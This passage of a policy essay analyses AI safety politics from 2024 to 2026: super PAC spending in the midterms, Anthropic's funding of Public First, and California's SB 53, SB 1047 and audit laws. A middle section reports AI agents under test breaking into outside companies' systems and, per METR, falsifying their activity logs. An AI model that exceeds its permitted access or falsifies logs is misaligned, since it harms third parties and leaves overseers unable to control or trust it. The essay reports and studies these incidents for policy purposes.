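Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a ban on state laws without federal rules to replace them much less likely. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump can still veto it, so a federal law may have to combine new duties for developers with some limit on what states can do. Companies would then get part of the uniformity they wanted, and the main dispute would be over how strict the federal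 duties should be.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

The companies and investors who wanted to override state laws also tried to influence who would write the federal law. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a16z had backed since August 2025, supports or opposes Democrats through Think Big and supports Republicans through American Mission. By early December the network had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built from federal filings.

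Four people gave about 93% of that money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. In Olson's terms, the industry was a privileged group. Ron Conway, the investor who had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, gave another $500,000.

| Group | Raised | Spent on candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PACs, to early December | $80.8 million | $37.6 million |
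| Meta's four groups, to 22 June | at least $65 million | $1.9 million |
| Public First's super PACs, to 22 October | $12.9 million | $23.3 million |

The Meta figures come from an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). Two of Meta's groups spent on state races in Texas and Illinois. The other two, one of them in California, held $65 million and were dormant in June. Unspent money can still help Meta, because a legislator who knows the company has $20 million ready for California elections may avoid a fight with it.

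Public First was the largest network on the safety side. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that its super PACs had spent more than they had reported raising, probably because some transfers from their parent nonprofit, Public First Action, had not yet appeared in the filings. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors. On the industry side, Leading the Future is affiliated with a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which cites The Intercept, Leading the Future's network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

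*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide that uses Transformer's campaign-finance tracker, put industry spending at $27.9 million by 6 November. It put spending by AI safety groups and their populist allies, who also campaign against data centres and job losses, at $44.4 million. Citation Needed attributes $37.6 million to Leading the Future alone, so the two trackers must be counting differently. But on either figure, the groups that wanted more regulation spent more on candidates than Leading the Future did.

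### The two state authors at the polls

In November 2025, while the RAISE Act was still on Hochul's desk, Leading the Future announced that Bores would be its first target. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, with the Democratic primary set for 23 June 2026. Attacking a bill's sponsor is an efficient way to discourage other legislators, because they may all take one expensive defeat as a warning.

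The attack on Bores drew at least as much spending in his favour. On 1 June the industry network was ahead, with about $4.1 million spent against him and $3 million from Public First for him. By the day before the vote, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, the totals were $8.1 million against and $10.8 million for. The final figures in Citation Needed's two trackers are $8.2 million against and $13.2 million for. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that this primary took $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all their primaries.

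Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, but the district did not choose an opponent of regulation. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First spent more than Leading the Future, and Bores, its candidate, still lost. The result is poor evidence that either side's money decides elections. It may still deter a state legislator who hopes to run for Congress and has no backer like Public First.

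Wiener ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Leading the Future appears not to have spent against him, since all of the $8.2 million it spent opposing candidates went against Bores. Public First Action, by contrast, gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that had spent $621,000 against one of Wiener's rivals, Saikat Chakrabarti. Abundant Future's backers included Garry Tan of Y Combinator, who had mocked SB 1047's supporters as effective altruists two years earlier.

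In October, Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind Wiener (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). Federal law would not have let it give his campaign that much directly, so the money must have gone on independent advertising. His opponents criticised him for accepting support from a group heavily funded by Anthropic. Wiener answered that the group backed him because he had been the first lawmaker in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation (Newsroom America, 2026, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push*).

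He won a close race in November, so $3 million may have helped him more than $13.2 million helped Bores. But he was also a well-known state senator who had represented the city for years.

Wiener now wants a federal AI regulator, mandatory testing and audits, whistleblower protection and a shutdown requirement. California lost most of these when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Wiener narrowed SB 53. Wiener cited a proposal by Ro Khanna, one of the eight members of Congress who had asked Newsom for that veto, as a model for the regulator. Pho (2026) cautioned in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* that it was unclear how much influence a first-term member would have.

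### Whether safety groups won the midterms

After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in Time, said that super PACs favourable to AI had struggled to turn their spending into victories. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, was also pleased. In its newsletter, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) pointed out that Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports rules on AI and data centres, had won all six races it entered.

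The first half of this assessment, that the industry did badly, holds up reasonably well. Leading the Future's largest expense in the general election was $5.2 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network spent most of its other general-election money on safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

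A high win rate would not have meant much in any case, because an industry that wants to look powerful can always give small sums to candidates who were going to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, advertised a 92% success rate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

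The claim that safety groups did well is harder to support, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press figures in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, according to third-quarter filings cited in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). They would therefore have had an excellent record even if their advertisements had no effect.

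Republicans supported by the safety side also tended to lose. Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques, a Republican in Alabama, who won his primary but lost in November even though the state had redrawn the district to favour his party. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost to the Democrat, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races in which most Republicans lost, whichever AI camp had backed them. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI policy, the two camps' Republicans should have fared differently.

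Many voters would not have learned a candidate's position on AI from these campaigns. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future supported both men through its two arms.

The best evidence that AI moved votes is an NBC exit poll, cited by Gage, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. That is a big change from 2024, when even campaigners for regulation admitted that AI was not a leading issue. But Hiscott and Hendrycks acknowledge that more voters named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The question also combined AI with data centres, so some of the 56% may have been concerned about electricity bills and had no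 opinion on safety plans for frontier models.

The industry lost much more clearly on data centres themselves, losing 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A ballot measure covers one issue, so voters do not have to weigh it against a candidate's other positions. People who live near a proposed data centre also each have far more at stake than the potential victims of a distant catastrophe, and they already know who their neighbours are. Under Olson's theory, they should therefore organise more easily. Their success does not show that a campaign about catastrophic risk could also succeed.

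Hashim wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results fit that view better than they fit either side's claims of victory. Safety groups gained a more sympathetic Congress mainly because Democrats won it. The groups' own spending probably mattered less for winning seats than for showing legislators that industry attacks would no longer go unanswered.

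### When an AI company pays for AI safety campaigns

Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it was giving Public First Action another $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. It said the group could not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. The condition has a limited effect, because Anthropic's funding for policy work and public education allows the group to spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's staff could also give as individuals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First's super PACs $1 million, and five of his colleagues gave a total of about $2.15 million. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the company also set up AnthroPAC, a committee that gives to candidates and takes up to $5,000 a year from each employee.

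Public First Action told Axios in June that it had raised over $80 million. Anthropic had given about a quarter of that, so the known figures don't quite establish Citation Needed's claim that Public First is funded chiefly by Anthropic. Most of the other donors are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from people who own shares in AI companies.

The people whom safety rules would protect are still a diffuse interest, since each has as little reason to pay for a campaign as in 2024. This is less true of the campaign's backers. Philanthropists paid for much of the campaign in 2024, and most of them had no more to gain from the law than anyone else. But Anthropic is a concentrated interest, as its stake in SB 53 showed, and critics say it is promoting policies that would help its business. Its employees have a similar interest to the extent that their wealth is in the company's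 shares, although many may have joined because they were already worried about AI.

An alliance of this kind can serve the public well as long as both allies want the same rules, but in 2024 they sometimes did not. Anthropic wanted Wiener to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division from his bill, while most voters in AIPI's poll wanted to keep it. A safety group that relied on Anthropic's money might hesitate to fight for such a provision.

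Since then, Anthropic has moved towards stricter regulation. In July 2024 it opposed most penalties that would apply before any harm had occurred. Two years later it wrote that transparency alone was not enough, and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and block the deployment of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Those powers go well beyond SB 53 and would apply to Anthropic too, so the company was probably seeking more than an easy advantage over its rivals.

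The public has no control over whether this funding continues. If Anthropic decided next year that regulation had gone far enough, Public First Action would lose its largest known donor, and the people it campaigns for would be no more able to replace the money than they were in 2024.

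## The AI break-ins of 2026 and California's audit laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had also entered outside companies' systems without permission. No public account mentions any injuries. The incidents were the first real test of the reporting rule in SB 53, which had been in force for six months.

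### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified at a hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August. His office receives incident reports under SB 53, and he told members that OpenAI's incident had not met the law's threshold. He said the state knew about the break-ins from "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

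The text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or bodily injury
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
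- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

The rule on loss of control describes what happened at OpenAI, except that nobody was injured. The rule on deception is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require an injury. It exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. In late August the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI could reply that the falsified logs did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Snow spoke before METR published its findings, so his answer may not be final.

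Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn. She overstated one of them, describing the test for loss of control as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage when a single injury is enough. But if a model shut down a city's computers without injuring anyone, its developer still might not have to tell the state. Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's new reporting portal had received any reports, and Snow did not say that it had.

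The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That reasoning is sensible for an ordinary data breach, but weaker when the AI model itself carried out the attack without human direction.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the break-in?

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because the bill had "multiple state pathways" that could trigger it. The table compares the facts of the incident with the bill's final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

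| Question | SB 1047's test | How clear is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a covered model? | more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | probably yes, but OpenAI's witness gave no figures |
| Was it the right kind of event? | a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", or a critical failure of controls | fairly clearly yes |
| Did it matter enough? | it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" | open to dispute |
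| When was the report due? | within 72 hours | depends on when OpenAI knew |

One of the two models involved in the break-ins was already public, and the other was an internal prototype. SB 1047 would have applied to both if they were large enough, since its duties began before training. But SB 53 explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) towards the 10^26 threshold. SB 1047 did not, so it might not have covered a model that passed the threshold only through this later training.

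OpenAI's staff had not asked the agents to break into another company, although OpenAI could argue that its staff were the users and had asked the agents to complete a test. The failure of the controls meant to confine the agents would also have counted as an event under the bill if it was "critical", a word the bill did not define.

The break-in caused nothing close to mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but SB 1047 required only an increase in the risk of such a harm. Wiener's side could argue that agents able to break into companies were loose on the internet for days and might have done much worse in that time. OpenAI could answer that the incident revealed a danger without increasing it. Wiener has the better argument, because the agents were outside OpenAI's control during the intrusion. Still, a court might have wanted more specific evidence of how a $500 million harm could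 have followed.

SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline would have run from when the developer learned of an incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the hearing, dates the hacking to 9–13 July. If OpenAI learned of it on the last day, it would have had to tell the attorney general by 16 July, five days before it told the public. SB 53's 15-day deadline, had it applied, would have been 28 July. But OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, so SB 1047 might have required a report much earlier.

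OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the break-in under SB 1047. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the break-in. SB 1047 banned the use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but made an exception for "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The attorney general could have argued that such a poorly contained test was not reasonable. The bill's duties on cybersecurity and reasonable care had no such exception.

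SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from January 2026, but a company could have waited until December to have its first, so OpenAI might not have had one before July. Nathan Calvin of Encode claimed only that California "could have started" to set up mandatory audits and require more precautions. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Both claims are easier to defend than the claim that the veto caused the break-in.

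One detail from the hearing supports Newsom's 2024 objection that smaller models could also be dangerous. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, said that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether the computing threshold should be lower. SB 1047 had the same 10^26 threshold, so it might not have covered that incident either.

### Newsom, Lofgren and Khanna respond

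Newsom's spokeswoman, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that its inquiry ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The break-in fell outside a different definition, that of a critical safety incident. The legislature can change that definition, but nothing in SB 53 requires anyone to review it.

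Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Most of the others declined to comment or did not reply. Khanna still preferred federal regulation and wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident. A federal regulator could cover developers in every state, which California can't easily do. But two years after the veto, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, so waiting for Congress to act had left California with SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047.

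### The state's lawsuit, and OpenAI's new position

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

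Bonta called OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a long-established legal claim against conduct that endangers or obstructs the community. Bonta's use of it gives some support to opponents of SB 1047 who said that existing law could already deal with harm from AI. But he sued four months after the break-in, and no court has yet decided whether the claim fits. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general a written safety protocol to compare with OpenAI's conduct.

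OpenAI's position had also changed since 2024, when it told Wiener to leave the risks of the most capable models to the federal government. After the break-in, its leaders publicly called for a stronger SB 53, Mission Local reported. At the August hearing, its witness, John Lindsay, said governments should set "clear and enforceable requirements" for the most capable models, including rigorous testing before release. He also listed safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, which SB 53 already required in some form. Asked how to close the gaps Bauer-Kahan had described, he said he was not a policy expert and offered to follow up after OpenAI's investigation.

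Snow told the committees that his office was still evaluating SB 53's thresholds. It had briefed developers on their reporting duties and was writing procedures for handling extreme incidents. The legislature ended its session on 31 August, apparently without changing the definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators had little time to act after OpenAI's disclosure, though in 2025 Wiener had taken only two months to expand SB 53 from a modest bill into a major one and then narrow it.

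### SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for recognising "independent verification organisations", outside bodies qualified to assess AI models. The Government Operations Agency must set the criteria by 1 January 2028. The organisations will need relevant expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also consult working groups about safety standards.

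AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025), an early version of the bill, lists Wiener as a coauthor.

Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework", so even a careless company can refuse an assessment.

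Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI did not want to "mark our own homework", and the company let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the break-in. But it limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. SB 1047 would have given an auditor access to unredacted documents and required a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls.

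California did make some AI audits compulsory that month. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires companion chatbot operators to have independent child-safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Parents are a large group, but each has an obvious personal stake in their child's safety, and several organisations already represented them in Sacramento.

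*SB 813* (2026), a July analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, as the bill's sponsor. Supporters included Oakland Privacy, the philanthropic group Omidyar Network, Mothers Against Media Addiction, and Eticas, an algorithm auditor that could gain business from the law. TechNet opposed the bill, arguing that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing different systems and that developers would face conflicting standards.

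The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 unless McNerney amended it. At the time, the bill proposed a seven-member state commission to write the standards, and the Chamber said no seven people could know enough about medicine, transport, infrastructure and every other use of AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or binding. These were reasonable objections, and the version Newsom signed put an existing agency in charge.

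The Chamber's opposition to AB 1405 is harder to reconcile with its past complaints. In a letter the committee quoted, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and resources. This was a fair argument against requiring audits immediately, but AB 1405 was meant to create the missing standards. The trade groups could reply that a registry with weak standards would make poor auditors look trustworthy.

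Encode would support SB 813 only if the legislature could choose some of the commissioners. McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one each, though this concession mattered only as long as the bill had a commission. He also accepted an amendment that made an audit under the new standards relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm from AI. A company could show a jury that it had passed an audit, but passing would not by itself end the case.

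The best argument for the two laws is that they prepare for compulsory audits later. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) described an earlier version of the bill as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state law. If a future bill requires developers to hire auditors, opponents will find it harder to say that nobody is qualified. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that was similar to SB 53 but required annual audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, so companies were willing to accept more than California's voluntary approach.

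### How an accident can help a diffuse interest

The break-in did not prompt either audit law. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan introduced their bills in 2025, and the Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 before the break-in. Illinois legislators had also voted for compulsory audits by then. The publicity may have helped the California bills in their final weeks, and McNerney referred to recent news about AI agents when Newsom signed SB 813. But both laws make audits voluntary, so their passage is weak evidence that the break-in overcame industry resistance.

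An accident can still change the political balance. News coverage tells people about a risk at no cost to campaigners, including many who would never have read a bill. An accident also makes the danger harder to dismiss. Critics had called Wiener's warnings science fiction, and after the break-in he could reply, "It turns out we were right". He was right that a model could escape its developer's control and attack someone else, but harm on the scale that SB 1047 was meant to prevent had not yet occurred.

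Greater salience can also change which vote is riskier for a legislator. In the earlier hypothetical district, voting against a popular safety bill lost a legislator 0.31% of the electorate, while voting for it lost 0.5%. If an accident doubles the share of supporters who care enough to switch, without changing anyone's opinion of the bill, voting against it loses 0.62%, more than voting for it.

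Accidents also give public officials a reason to act. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, a Republican, joined other states in demanding answers from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Taxpayers fund these investigations whether or not they care about AI, which solves the free-rider problem as long as the official stays interested.

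But an accident can have these effects only if the public finds out about it. Mission Local cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident that had not previously been disclosed. A narrow reporting rule lets companies keep such news from voters as well as regulators. The news might lead voters to demand stricter rules, so a company that expects a political backlash has a reason to stay quiet.

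Opponents of SB 1047 can point out that the 2026 break-ins were a warning rather than a catastrophe. On this view, Newsom was right to wait for evidence, because the state can now write rules for a problem it understands. Waiting works if minor accidents come first and legislators respond before something worse happens, but neither is certain. There might be no comparable warning before an AI model helped someone release a dangerous virus, and a law passed afterwards would come too late to prevent the deaths.

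In the earlier invented example, a safety rule costs $250 million a year and the disaster costs $100 billion. If there is a 10% chance that the first serious accident is that disaster, waiting for the accident before passing the rule means accepting an expected loss of $10 billion, as much as the rule would cost in 40 years. This comparison assumes that the rule would have prevented the disaster, which many critics of SB 1047 doubted.

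## Which explanation fits the outcomes

Different people decided the contests over AI safety law between 2024 and 2026, and the safety side did much better with some deciders than with others.

| Contest | Who decided | How public it was | AI companies | What the safety side won | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 in the legislature, 2024 | committee chairs, then both houses | recorded votes, private talks on amendments | split: Google, Meta and OpenAI against, Anthropic cautiously favourable after amendments | passage, with yearly audits and whistleblower protection | a new regulator, most penalties before harm, pricing rules |
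| SB 1047 veto, 2024 | Newsom | a published message after private lobbying | the same split | a promise to work on a new bill | the whole bill |
| SB 53, 2025 | both houses and Newsom | recorded votes, private talks on amendments | split: Anthropic in favour, OpenAI seeking exemptions | published safety plans, incident reports, fines without proof of harm | audits, the duty of care, the ban on unsafe releases |
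| RAISE Act, 2025 | Hochul, after both houses | private talks after recorded votes | many against the June text; OpenAI and Anthropic for the final one | 72-hour reports, a state oversight office | the ban on unsafe releases, most of the penalties |
| Pre-emption, 2025–26 | the US Senate, then Trump | a recorded vote, then an executive order | OpenAI, Google and Meta for national rules | state laws still in force | nothing yet, though the order threatens lawsuits |
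| Audit laws, 2026 | both houses and Newsom | recorded votes, soon after the break-ins | split: OpenAI in favour, trade associations against | standards and a registry for auditors | any duty on frontier developers to hire one |

Safety campaigners did best in recorded floor votes and worst in governors' offices and private talks. Five possible explanations are that money bought the results, that access to one decision-maker mattered most, that SB 1047 lost on its merits, that a process with many veto points favours existing law, and that the public agreed with the bill but didn't care much about it.

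### Money, and three opponents for every supporter

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, although opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in late August 2024, according to a Senate tally that Pluribus News reported. If money bought the result, a bill with far more organised opposition than support should have failed wherever opponents could reach the people voting.

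The tally counted names, not dollars, so a defender of the money account could discount it. But nobody knows what either side spent on the bill, which leaves that account without evidence. A better defense is that the yes votes may have carried little political risk. The American Prospect reported an initial Assembly count of 41 to 9. The bill needed 41 votes, so the other seven supporters added their names when it was already safe. Some members may also have expected a veto, which would let them please voters without hurting the industry. Still, 41 members supplied the necessary votes, and any of them could have abstained, as nine Democrats did.

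The tally is also misleading because opposition tends to grow when a bill is doing well. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found that organisations commit resources when they see a real chance of change and a mobilised rival. The late rush of opponents to SB 1047 was therefore partly a sign that the bill had a real chance of passing.

Their study is the best available test of the explanation based on money because of how they chose their cases. They sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue he or she had worked on. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to the fees that social workers could charge in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped everyone involved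 into "sides" that wanted the same outcome, and followed each issue for about four years.

The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more to campaigns did so on 47%. Neither figure differs reliably from 50%. One reason is that rich and poor groups are often on the same side, so they win or lose together. Another is that a wealthy side tends to provoke wealthy opposition.

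Money helped when one side had far more of it, which happened on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy won six of the seven issues on which they had a large advantage, and challengers got some change on five of the twelve on which they had one. In a statistical model that allowed for other influences, a challenger's chance of getting some change within two years rose from 17% at the 20th percentile of relative resources to 32% at the 80th, so even well-resourced challengers usually failed.

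Baumgartner and colleagues warn that existing policy may reflect what wealthy groups won years earlier, so their method could understate the power of money. This is less of a concern for SB 1047. California had no frontier AI law in 2024 mainly because the technology was new, and the companies had not spent decades preventing one.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, estimated that people with middling incomes had almost no influence on federal policy. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. The estimated influence on the outcome was 0.76 for the views of people at the 90th income percentile, 0.56 for the positions of interest groups, and 0.03 for the views of people with middling incomes.

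Bashir (2015) showed that the last figure is unreliable. Middle-income and affluent Americans had such similar preferences that it is hard to separate their effects statistically. When he generated artificial data in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent, Gilens and Page's method still estimated average citizens' influence at roughly zero in over 20% of trials. Gilens and Page's full model also explained less than 10% of the variation in outcomes. They replied to their critics in an article quoted by Election Law Blog, which called some of the critiques sensible.

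Even the undisputed figures make the veto less surprising. According to Bashir, when at least 80% of middle-income Americans wanted a change, they got it 47% of the time, and affluent Americans got it 52% of the time at the same level of support. SB 1047 had less than 80% support in the fairest poll. It is also unclear whether the affluent opposed the bill, since wealthy donors and investors were prominent on both sides. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) described opinion on the bill as roughly split within large corporations, leading researchers and both political parties.

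Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) offers a way to reconcile the two studies. The total resources on each side may cancel out while the positions of a few entrenched groups still affect the outcome. On that view, the opposition of Google and the California Chamber of Commerce to SB 1047 would matter much more than the total of 150 opponents. But Newsom signed AB 1405, one of the 2026 audit laws, even though the Chamber opposed it too.

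Money explains the outcome on federal pre-emption least well. Some of the richest companies in the world wanted national rules to replace state ones, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws.

Companies may gain more influence from their expertise than from their spending. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a study of how law can keep up with AI, notes that regulators must learn about the industry they regulate and that their knowledge quickly goes stale. It also argues that unequal economic stakes encourage regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. Anthropic's detailed letter of July 2024 fits the expertise explanation better than any donation does, because it gave legislators information about safety testing that few outsiders had.

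### The person with the last word

If access to one decision-maker mattered most, we would expect legislatures to pass safety bills and governors to veto or weaken them. That happened to SB 1047 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Pluribus News reported two related cases from 2024: Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut effectively killed a broad AI bill by threatening to veto it, and Governor Jared Polis of Colorado reluctantly signed one.

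All four governors were Democrats who were warier of AI regulation than their legislatures. A shared cause is a more likely explanation than separate personal connections in each state. Voters tend to hold a governor responsible for the whole state's economy, while a legislator can more easily take credit for one bill.

Federal evidence confirms that the executive matters a great deal. In Baumgartner and colleagues' model, a side seeking change had a 24% chance of getting some within two years if the president's administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6% chance if it was. The administration defended existing policy on 18 issues, and significant change followed within two years on only one of them.

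*Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner 2015) cites a still more striking result from the published book: the side with more high-level officials won 78% of the time. That figure calls for caution because the book's 2008 manuscript had put it at 45%, based on only 31 issues. Mahoney and Baumgartner also argue that officials prefer to lead on issues where they expect to succeed, so some of those officials will have joined the winning side because they expected it to win.

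None of this shows that lobbyists' access changed an official's mind. Newsom had shown enthusiasm for AI well before the veto. KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* noted that in 2024 he signed an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia, started a trial of AI for tax advice and introduced an AI tool to help connect homeless people with services. A governor who already agrees with an industry will take its calls and do what it wants, so the calls need not have caused the decision.

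The accounts of who had influence are also rough guesses. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which is partisan, concluded that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the most confrontational campaign but may not have had the most political influence.

The access account does not easily explain what Newsom did next. The companies' lobbyists still had their connections in 2025, yet he signed SB 53. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he signed both audit laws in 2026 over the opposition of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that feared a separate Californian regime. OpenAI supported them. Access may have helped companies soften these laws, but it did not let them block every bill.

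### The merits, and a threshold Newsom kept

Perhaps SB 1047 failed because it was a poor bill. Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) that there were "sensible proposals for AI regulations" and that SB 1047 was not one of them. If Ng was right and Governor Newsom judged the bill on its merits, we would expect a later bill to correct the faults Newsom named and keep whatever he had not objected to.

In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for regulating models based on their size and cost. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. His defenders can reply that SB 53 asks much less of the companies it covers, so an imperfect threshold does less damage. Whether this reply works depends on which kind of mistake the threshold makes.

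Suppose a company spends $150 million training a large model that turns out to be harmless. SB 1047 would have made the company pay for tests and yearly audits, whereas SB 53 mainly requires documents that, as Transformer observed, most leading developers already published, though inconsistently. Wrongly including a harmless model therefore costs its developer much less under SB 53, and on this point the lighter duties do make Newsom's veto of SB 1047 consistent with his signing of SB 53.

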